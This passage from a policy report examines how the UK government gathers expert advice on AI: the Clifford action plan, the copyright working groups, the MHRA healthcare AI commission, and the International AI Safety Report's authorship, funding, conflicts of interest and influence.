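| At least 20 times more public computing power for AI research by 2030 | The Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol opened fully in July 2025, but the target is still years away |
| Continued support for the Institute | It reported funding of £66 million a year and priority access to public computing |
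| Looser copyright rules for AI training | Writers and musicians strongly opposed the change |

Most of these are appointments, sites and budgets, which a government can announce quickly. It will take longer to find out whether they produce the faster growth, better public services and strong British AI companies that the plan was meant to deliver. A growth zone, for instance, is of little use until it has a data centre connected to the electricity grid.

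Clifford was not responsible for everything in the table. Isambard-AI was under construction before his review began, and the Institute already had political support. The growth zones are a better example of his influence, because the plan named the idea and ministers adopted it immediately. Others did the work of setting them up, and when Leung stepped down, AI minister Kanishka Narayan credited her with establishing the zones across the country.

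Clifford also had influence because he wrote recommendations that ministers were already inclined to accept, and they then brought him in to push departments to act on them. At one day a week, he would have had about 28 working days to do this from January to July 2025. His involvement probably helped the plan survive its first months, when many reports by outsiders are forgotten. But it also meant that the government's main outside adviser on AI was judging the progress of his own plan, and no other outsider had the job of asking whether it was the right one.

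## UK expert groups on copyright and medical AI

In 2025 the British government also took advice from groups on narrower subjects than Clifford's plan. Ministers brought creative organisations and AI companies together to discuss copyright, and officials chaired the discussions. The medicines regulator set up a commission on AI in healthcare, which had an outside chair and was promised independence.

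### Why ministers brought the two sides together on copyright

Ministers needed help because their proposal had so little support. In December 2024 they had proposed letting AI developers train models on copyright works unless the owner opted out. About 11,500 people and organisations responded, according to DSIT's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Of those who used the online survey, 88% wanted developers to be required to get a licence in every case, and 3% supported the government's plan. Most responses came from the creative industries and more than 3,000 followed a template, so the figures are a poor guide to public opinion, though they do show how hard it would be to win those industries over.

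The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 then required the government to publish a report on copyright and AI, with an economic assessment, by 18 March 2026.

The previous government had tried to broker a voluntary code between the two sides, but the talks broke down, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Gill Dennis, a copyright specialist at the firm, warned that earlier working groups had "failed to agree on a way forward".

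### Who took part in the copyright groups

The technology and culture secretaries held three roundtables, two in July 2025 and one in September. The first brought OpenAI, Meta and Amazon together with Sony Music, the Guardian and the Publishers Association, among others. Four technical working groups followed. The table sorts organisations by their main business, using the attendance lists in the UK government's *Copyright and AI technical working group* (2025).

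| Group | Met in 2025 | Chair | Creative and media | Technology | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wider protections for creators | 24 November | Ruth Hannant, culture department | 7 | 6 | 2 |
| Control and technical standards | 25 November | Tom Crick, culture department | 5 | 7 | 3 |
| Information and transparency | 2 December | Ollie Ilott, DSIT | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Licensing | 4 December | Adam Williams, Intellectual Property Office | 9 | 4 | 3 |

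"Other" covers research centres, a library, a law firm and bodies that fit neither side. Some of these classifications are debatable. Adobe, for example, counts as a technology company here, but many of its customers are artists.

Creative and media organisations had 29 of the 62 places and technology companies had 23, so neither side had a majority. But seven organisations, all from the technology side, attended two groups each: Anthropic, BT, Cloudflare, Google, Meta, Synthesia and the trade association techUK. Google and Cloudflare, for instance, attended the groups on standards and transparency. The creative organisations mostly divided up by trade. Actors and photographers discussed protection against AI copies of people, while the societies that collect royalties for writers and artists discussed licensing. No consumer organisation attended any of the four groups.

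### The rules of the copyright groups

Before the first roundtable, DSIT (2025) announced that the talks would help finalise the groups' terms of reference, so the participants had some say in their own rules.

Members of Parliament found it hard to learn more about the groups. In September 2025 one asked for their membership, minutes and terms of reference. At the end of October the AI minister answered another question in *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2025), saying that DSIT was still setting up the groups and would publish the terms "in due course". He had shared the attendance lists for the ministers' meetings with the participants. DSIT's *Copyright and AI technical working group* (2025) gives the terms' publication date as 15 December, after all four groups had met.

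The attendance lists name organisations but not the people they sent, so outsiders cannot check an individual's interests. This matters less than it would on a panel of independent experts, because the interests of companies such as Sony Music and Meta are well known. The omission is a bigger problem for the academics and lawyers in the "other" column, who may have clients or funders on one side.

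The standards group met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants share what they heard but not reveal who said it. The rule may have encouraged companies to be frank, but it also prevents the public from learning which of them opposed a particular idea.

Each group had met once by the time of DSIT's December statement. The government's final report refers to the standards group's "first meeting" but does not describe a second. Officials also met participants separately, so most of the detailed discussion may have happened outside the group meetings.

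### What the copyright groups changed

The groups agreed on little that could settle the dispute. According to the UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the transparency group generally accepted that creators need useful information about training data. Some participants wanted developers to keep detailed records that copyright owners could consult, but others thought this too burdensome, especially for small companies.

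The standards group disagreed about where to put instructions to AI developers. Some participants preferred data attached to each song, picture or text, which allows finer control, but the data often disappears when someone copies or uploads the file. Others preferred instructions for a whole website, such as the robots.txt file, which lists the pages that automated programs may visit. Some also supported a law requiring developers to obey such instructions. Most participants favoured labelling content made wholly by AI, but some warned against labelling everything that AI had helped to produce. The chairs of the EU's labelling code had faced the same problem.

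In March 2026 the government announced that the opt-out plan was no longer its preferred option. The groups probably had little influence on this decision, because the consultation had closed nine months before they first met and had already shown how unpopular the plan was. The government cited the consultation among its reasons, along with gaps in the evidence and rapid changes in AI.

The four expert groups may have had more effect on what came next, which was mainly a plan for more expert work. The government proposed to work with industry and experts on best practice for transparency, labelling and technical standards, and to decide later whether to legislate. The creative industries avoided a new exception to copyright, and AI companies avoided, for now, a legal duty to disclose their training data.

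Phelan's petition, *Protect creators' rights*, later asked for that duty. It collected more than 10,000 signatures, so the government had to reply. On 27 August 2026, the government said it was considering the idea as part of a review of how creators can control their work online. It was also setting up a working group for smaller and independent creative organisations, which suggests that ministers thought the earlier groups had not heard enough from them.

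A government consultation on digital replicas (realistic AI copies of a person's voice or face), planned for the summer, is late. Caroline Dinenage, the committee chair, asked when it would begin in a letter of 13 October, the House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026). She also asked about progress on a labelling taskforce, whose interim report was due in the autumn, and about the review of creators' control.

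Dinenage first asked which minister was now responsible for copyright and AI. This was unclear because the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) moved AI strategy to the Cabinet Office when DSIT closed but did not mention copyright. The new business department had answered the petition, while Dinenage sent her letter to the culture department. The closure also made it easier to lose advice that DSIT had requested.

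### The healthcare commission and its members

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medicines and medical devices, including some medical software. On 26 September 2025 it launched a commission to advise on new rules for AI in healthcare. The commission has no basis in statute, and the MHRA provides its secretariat. The MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* lists 12 members:

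| Member | Main post |
|---|---|
| Alastair Denniston (chair) | Professor of regulatory science, University of Birmingham, and hospital eye specialist |
| Henrietta Hughes (deputy chair) | Patient Safety Commissioner for England |
| Brian Anderson | Chief executive, Coalition for Health AI |
| Ricardo Baptista Leite | Chief executive, HealthAI |
| Jennifer Dixon | Chief executive, Health Foundation |
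| Neil Lawrence | Professor of machine learning, University of Cambridge |
| Vish Ratnasuriya | General practitioner and chair of Our Health Partnership |
| Gabriella Spinelli | Director of a centre for regulatory science, Brunel University of London |
| Barry Stein | Chief clinical innovation officer, Hartford HealthCare |
| Richard Stubbs | Chief executive, Health Innovation Yorkshire & Humber |
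| Cathie Sudlow | Director, Usher Institute, University of Edinburgh |
| Richard Susskind | President, Society for Computers and Law |

None of the biographies lists a job at a company that builds the most advanced models, but the members are not necessarily neutral about AI in hospitals. Anderson, Baptista Leite and Stubbs run organisations that promote the responsible use of AI or other innovation in healthcare, and Stein introduces AI across a large American hospital group. Lawrence holds a Cambridge chair named after DeepMind and is also chief scientist at Trent AI. Hughes is the only member whose job is to promote patient safety.

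These links may be harmless, and people with no experience of medical AI would have been poor advisers. But the MHRA does not say on its page how it chose the members, whether it pays them or what interests they declared. By contrast, the Commission held an open call for the EU's Scientific Panel and publishes the members' declarations of interests.

### How the healthcare commission worked

The AI companies took part at a lower level, in the commission's four working groups. The membership list (MHRA, 2026) includes Apple, Google DeepMind, Microsoft AI and Palantir, as well as specialist firms such as Brainomix and Skin Analytics. Before the commission's third meeting, all four groups discussed how to monitor AI products after they go on sale and gave the commission their recommendations, according to the MHRA.

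This arrangement let the commission hear from companies without giving them a place among the 12 members. The conflict of interest remained, because a supplier that can explain how its product fails also has a reason to prefer tests that the product would pass. Heidi AI, for example, sells ambient voice technology, which listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's notes. The company had a place in the working groups, and ambient voice technology was one of the first subjects for interim guidance.

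According to the MHRA's *Summary minutes*, the commission first met on 15 October 2025 and planned to meet monthly until May 2026. It kept to that pace at first, holding its sixth meeting on 20 March. Even short minutes were an improvement on the public record of the copyright groups, whose discussions are known mainly from a few paragraphs in the government's report.

The commission also gathered views more widely, including through a public call for evidence. By April 2026, more than 30 organisations and 117 clinicians and other representatives had attended roundtables on particular parts of healthcare, according to the MHRA's *Shaping the future of healthcare* (2026). The commission's leaders planned to answer questions from patients and the public in an open webinar on 20 May.

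### What the healthcare commission recommended

The commission recommended stronger powers for the MHRA, including to act against AI products that fall below the required standard. It also wanted patients to have clear information about these products and to know when AI is used in their care. It called for a "proportionate" approach to telling them, according to the UK government's *Independent commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint*. That term is open to argument, since a patient may want to know that software read her scan but not that it booked the appointment.

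The call for stronger powers would be more persuasive from a body with no ties to the MHRA, which set up the commission, ran its secretariat and sent its chief executive to at least one meeting. The members may well have reached the same conclusion without the agency's involvement, since a regulator that cannot enforce its rules is of little use. But anyone who thinks the agency should have fewer powers, or that another body should regulate medical AI, could reasonably ask how seriously the commission considered those options.

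The UK government's *New Commission to help accelerate NHS use of AI* quotes Lawrence Tallon, the MHRA's chief executive, promising at the commission's launch that the agency "will act on the recommendations". When the recommendations arrived, the government and the MHRA promised only to consider them carefully and respond formally later. They do not appear to have responded formally by early December 2026. The MHRA had planned to publish the new framework in 2026, so it will probably miss that date. New enforcement powers could take longer because they would probably need legislation.

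### Invitation or an open call

Neither group seems to have recruited through an open competition. Inviting members is usually faster. The healthcare commission met 19 days after its launch, while the EU's Scientific Panel took almost a year to get from its call for applicants to its appointments. On copyright, however, more than four months passed between the first ministerial roundtable and the first technical group, even though DSIT already knew most of the organisations it wanted.

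Large companies and national trade associations rarely need an open call because officials already know how to reach them, but an independent illustrator or a small hospital software firm might need one. The government can later include groups it left out, as it now plans to do for small creative organisations, but others will already have had the first chance to shape the discussion.

### Interested parties or independent experts

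The healthcare commission produced recommendations, while the copyright groups mainly recorded who disagreed about what. This is partly because the government set them up differently. Denniston and his colleagues on the commission had to deliver a text by a fixed date. Officials chaired the copyright groups, which didn't have to agree on anything, and ministers kept the job of writing the conclusions.

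The subject probably mattered more. In copyright, a rule that saves AI companies money may cost writers and musicians income, and a panel of professors could not have made either side accept the loss. Hospitals, patients and software firms also disagree about medical AI, but most want a clear way to get safe products approved. The two cases therefore don't show that independent experts always do better than interested parties.

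Interested parties are good at showing ministers what each side can tolerate, and they know practical details that an academic may miss. They are much less useful for establishing facts. When one side says detailed disclosure would be cheap and the other says it would ruin small companies, someone with no stake in the answer has to check. The copyright groups included a few academics, but nobody asked them to check such claims. A small independent panel could have done so and left the political choice to ministers.

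### The DSIT College of Experts

Experts can also advise the government by joining a standing pool, without waiting for a minister to set up a group. DSIT had one called the College of Experts, whose members were outside specialists officials could consult. Its future is unclear because the Cabinet Office's account of DSIT's closure does not mention it. A good first step for anyone interested is to ask the new business department, which took over much of DSIT's science work, whether the college still recruits and on what terms.

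## The experts behind the International AI Safety Report

The British government also pays for expert advice that it shares with other countries. The International AI Safety Report summarises research on what general-purpose AI can do, its risks and how to reduce them. According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025*, 30 nations agreed to create it at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. As host, the UK commissioned Yoshua Bengio to produce the report and supplied a secretariat from its AI Security Institute. The UK promised to run the secretariat until the report had a long-term international home, and was still running it when the newest edition came out in February 2026.

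The EU has one seat on the report's advisory panel. In July 2025 its nominee was Juha Heikkilä, an adviser in the AI Office, according to the member list in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*. France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain nominate their own members. All these nominees can comment on drafts, but neither the EU nor its member states approve the text.

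### Who does the work

The table uses the list of contributors in the February 2026 edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026).

| Role | Number | Chosen by | Pay | Power over the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | 1 | UK government | Unclear | Final decision |
| Expert Advisory Panel | 32 | 29 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) | None mentioned | Comments on drafts |
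| Writers | 33 | Chair | Paid through a contractor | Write and revise the drafts |
| Senior advisers | 24 | Chair | None mentioned | Guidance and comments |
| Outside reviewers | 48 organisations and about 70 individuals | Not explained | None mentioned | Comments on drafts |

As a direct ministerial appointee, Bengio may have received only expenses. He could not supervise 33 writers closely in 26 days a year, so the two lead writers, Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl, and the three chapter leads must have done much of the editing.

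Many panel members are not outside experts in the usual sense. Heikkilä is a Commission official, and the British nominee in July 2025 was DSIT's chief scientific adviser. Members agree to promote the report's findings at home, and some act mainly as go-betweens. Ciarán Seoighe, deputy head of Ireland's research funding agency, told Silicon Republic in *‘The stakes are high’* that he connected the report with Irish specialists.

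Writing is the role most open to people early in their careers. For the interim report, the *Call for applications* from Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, offered pay and co-author credit for one or two weeks of full-time work in March 2024. Applicants had to be near the end of a PhD or have equivalent experience, with a strong knowledge of a subject such as AI misuse or model testing. Each writer would draft one or more sections of up to ten pages, then revise them after comments from the panel and others.

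The work later became longer and more formal. Planning for the 2026 edition began in February 2025, a year before publication. DSIT's procurement notice of April 2025, *International Resource* (2025), states that the institute needed an outside organisation to find, employ and pay the specialists. The award notice, also titled *International Resource* (2025), shows that Mila received the contract without a competition. The contract was worth £720,000 and ran from June 2025 to March 2026. Even if all of the money had gone to the 33 writers, they would have received about £22,000 each on average.

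### Who settles disputed wording

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the rules for the first report, which gave the chair the final decision on its scope, writers and wording. The panel had to meet at least twice for each report. The chair and the secretariat would seek agreement among its members. If that failed, the chair would decide, and members could then ask for their disagreement to appear in a footnote or an appendix.

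This gives governments less power than they have over the UN's climate science panel, the IPCC, which Mila named as the model for the report. Governments approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line, so one country can hold up a sentence. When DSIT announced the AI panel in February 2024, Bengio overstated the Bletchley countries' role by saying that they would "all have a hand in its writing", since their nominees can only comment.

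Only Ireland put its disagreement on record in the interim report. Seoighe objected that the tone was "excessively negative" and might suggest to policymakers that the outlook was bleak whatever they did. He also wanted later editions to cover effects on education and democracy, and called the lack of material on fundamental rights assessments a significant omission. Bengio did not have to rewrite the report in response, but readers could see the objection. The 2025 and 2026 editions have no section on differing views. Perhaps nobody asked for one, or the chair resolved the disputes earlier.

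The UK government's claim that there was "no industry or government influence over the content" of the 2025 report is too strong. It would be more accurate to say that no government or company had a veto. The secretariat collects the panel's comments, coordinates the resulting edits and advises the chair on whom to appoint, and most of its staff in 2026 came from the AI Security Institute.

### Company reviewers and other interests

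Bengio (2024) explained in *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* that he had kept companies out of the interim report to avoid conflicts of interest. He then invited them to submit evidence for the next edition, because they had driven most of the recent progress and published much of the risk research that the report cited.

Companies have since commented on drafts of both full reports. The first lists 14, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Chinese developer Zhipu. Eighteen companies reviewed the 2026 edition. They included OpenAI, which was not on the first list, but not Zhipu. The writers decide which comments to accept. None of the editions prints the comments, so readers cannot tell whether a company softened a passage about its own products.

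Mila's call barred commercial employees only from being writers. Governments choose their own panel members, and Japan chose Hiroaki Kitano, the chief technology officer of Sony Group. Pascale Fung was a senior adviser to the first full report. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) notes that she contributed before taking a job at Meta, but does not state how long before.

The 2024 rules also called for transparency about contributors' interests, but none of the three editions includes declarations of interest. They give an affiliation for each writer and senior adviser. The 2026 edition lists its informal reviewers by name only, so it does not identify one of them, James Manyika, as a senior Google executive.

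The interim report disclosed its sources' ties to AI companies more carefully than those of the experts behind it. An asterisk marks each reference that an AI company published, and each preprint with at least half of its authors at AI companies.

Other international scientific bodies go further. According to Tech Policy Press, the European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations of interests in a searchable database, and the World Health Organization discloses members' interests before meetings and reports. The IPCC keeps individual forms confidential but has a standing committee review them. Even the IPCC's method would help here, because someone other than the chair would check for conflicts.

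Such a committee might look at Bengio's own position. He advises Mila, the institute that held the £720,000 contract, and helps to choose the writers it pays. DSIT justified the award by citing the need for technical specialists, and Mila had already helped to deliver two editions. There is no sign that anyone behaved improperly.

### The editions so far

The interim report came out on 17 May 2024, according to the UK government's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*. Two full reports have followed, with two shorter "key updates" between them.

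| Edition | Published | Contributors | Intended occasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report | May 2024 | 75 | Seoul summit |
| First full report | January 2025 | 96 | Paris summit |
| First key update | October 2025 | Over 100, for the series as a whole | None |
| Second key update | November 2025 | Over 100, for the series as a whole | None |
| Second full report | February 2026 | Over 100 | India summit |

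The totals include people who did very different amounts of work. Of the 96 contributors to the first full report, 33 were panel members and 32 were senior advisers, so fewer than a third wrote it. The chair, panel, writers and advisers for the 2026 edition add up to fewer than 100, so the official total probably includes some reviewers.

The updates were introduced because AI was advancing quickly. Writing for the first full report ended on 5 December 2024, and before it was published OpenAI announced results from a new model, o3, that beat all earlier models on several hard tests. Bengio therefore added a note at the front warning that AI had gained capabilities since the experts finished. In the press release for the second update, AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, he said the aim was to give decision-makers "timely updates" between full reports.

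A yearly report still goes out of date quickly. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour. By December, agents often finished work that would take a skilled person a day or more.

The United States dropped off the panel between the two full reports. It still had a nominee, a Commerce Department lawyer, in July 2025, but *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) lists 29 nations, down from 30, and the US is the one missing. The list of contributors gives no reason. The loss was more political than scientific, since American academics still wrote and reviewed much of the report.

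### What governments have done with it

Ministers have praised the report. According to DSIT, the technology secretary Peter Kyle called the first full edition a tool to inform policy, and the French minister Clara Chappaz said the work should continue in the long term. The AI minister Kanishka Narayan described the 2026 edition as "an essential tool for policymakers". This praise is weak evidence of influence, because the UK had commissioned the report and France was about to host the summit that would discuss it. Presenting a report at a summit also does not show that it changed what governments agreed there.

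The report has had more concrete uses outside the UK and EU. In Canada, CIFAR (2025), a research organisation, cited the first full report in a call for proposals on AI safety, so the report may have affected which projects got funding. The Australian government's *International AI safety report 2026* (2025) summarises the findings for a national audience and names the Australians who took part. It is much harder to identify a British or EU decision that the report changed.

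In the EU, its influence may have come mainly through people. Five of the thirteen experts who led the drafting of the code of practice for general-purpose AI also had roles in the first full report:

- Bengio chaired it.
- Daniel Privitera was its lead writer.
- Rishi Bommasani was one of the other writers.
- Marietje Schaake was a senior adviser.
- Nuria Oliver was Spain's nominee on the panel.

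The two jobs overlapped in autumn 2024, and the four systemic risks in the final code have close counterparts in the report. This does not prove that one text shaped the other, because governments at Bletchley had already singled out misuse, cybersecurity and control in 2023, and the code's drafters left out other subjects that the report covered, such as the labour market. But officials with questions about the evidence could ask the people who had just finished summarising it.

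Two members of the Scientific Panel, Bengio and Mantas Mazeika, have also helped produce the report. The panel's chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, informally reviewed the 2026 edition. If the AI Office asks the panel about a risk, it may hear from some of the same experts who worked on the report. That makes the advice consistent, but agreement between the panel and the report should count for less than agreement between groups with no members in common.

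### Why it makes no recommendations

The International AI Safety Report doesn't tell ministers what to do, which is its most obvious limitation for them. The 2024 rules require it to be neutral on policy, and the 2026 edition repeats that it makes no specific recommendations. Bengio says this is because the report should give governments evidence for decisions that are theirs to make. In the interim report, he and the other contributors stressed that they still disagreed about AI's capabilities, its risks and how to address them.

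There is also a practical case for this. China and the United States both had nominees on the first panel, and they were unlikely to endorse the same list of regulations. A report that took sides on the AI Act would also have been awkward for a British secretariat to publish.

Because the report is neutral, however, it leaves officials to decide when to act, which is the judgement they need the most help with. The 2026 edition calls this an "evidence dilemma", because governments that act early may lock in measures that do not work, while those that wait for firm evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report does compare methods of managing risk and describe their weaknesses, so a reader can often work out which ones the evidence favours.

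A summary of evidence is never entirely neutral, because writing one involves choosing which risks deserve a chapter. In its conclusion, the interim report even invoked the precautionary principle to argue for "an urgent need to broker consensus" and for spending more on understanding the risks. Most readers would call that a mild recommendation.

The 2026 edition dropped bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, which the 2025 edition had covered, to concentrate on risks from the most advanced models. Bengio explained that careful analysis is most valuable where uncertainty is greatest, and that the UN's new scientific panel on AI would cover the broader subjects. The change moved the report further from what Ireland had asked for in 2024. A regulator dealing with biased recruitment software will find less in the 2026 edition than in the previous one.

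The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, credited the project with achieving a great deal in a short time but criticised its design and its uncertain future. That future is still uncertain, as Bengio's appointment and Mila's contract both ran only until March 2026 and no newer edition seems to have appeared by early December. Bengio now also co-chairs the UN panel, which released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). That report covers seven areas, including human rights, child safety and the economy. If the UK stops paying for its own report, the work is most likely to continue at the UN panel, though the British government would then have much less say in who does it.
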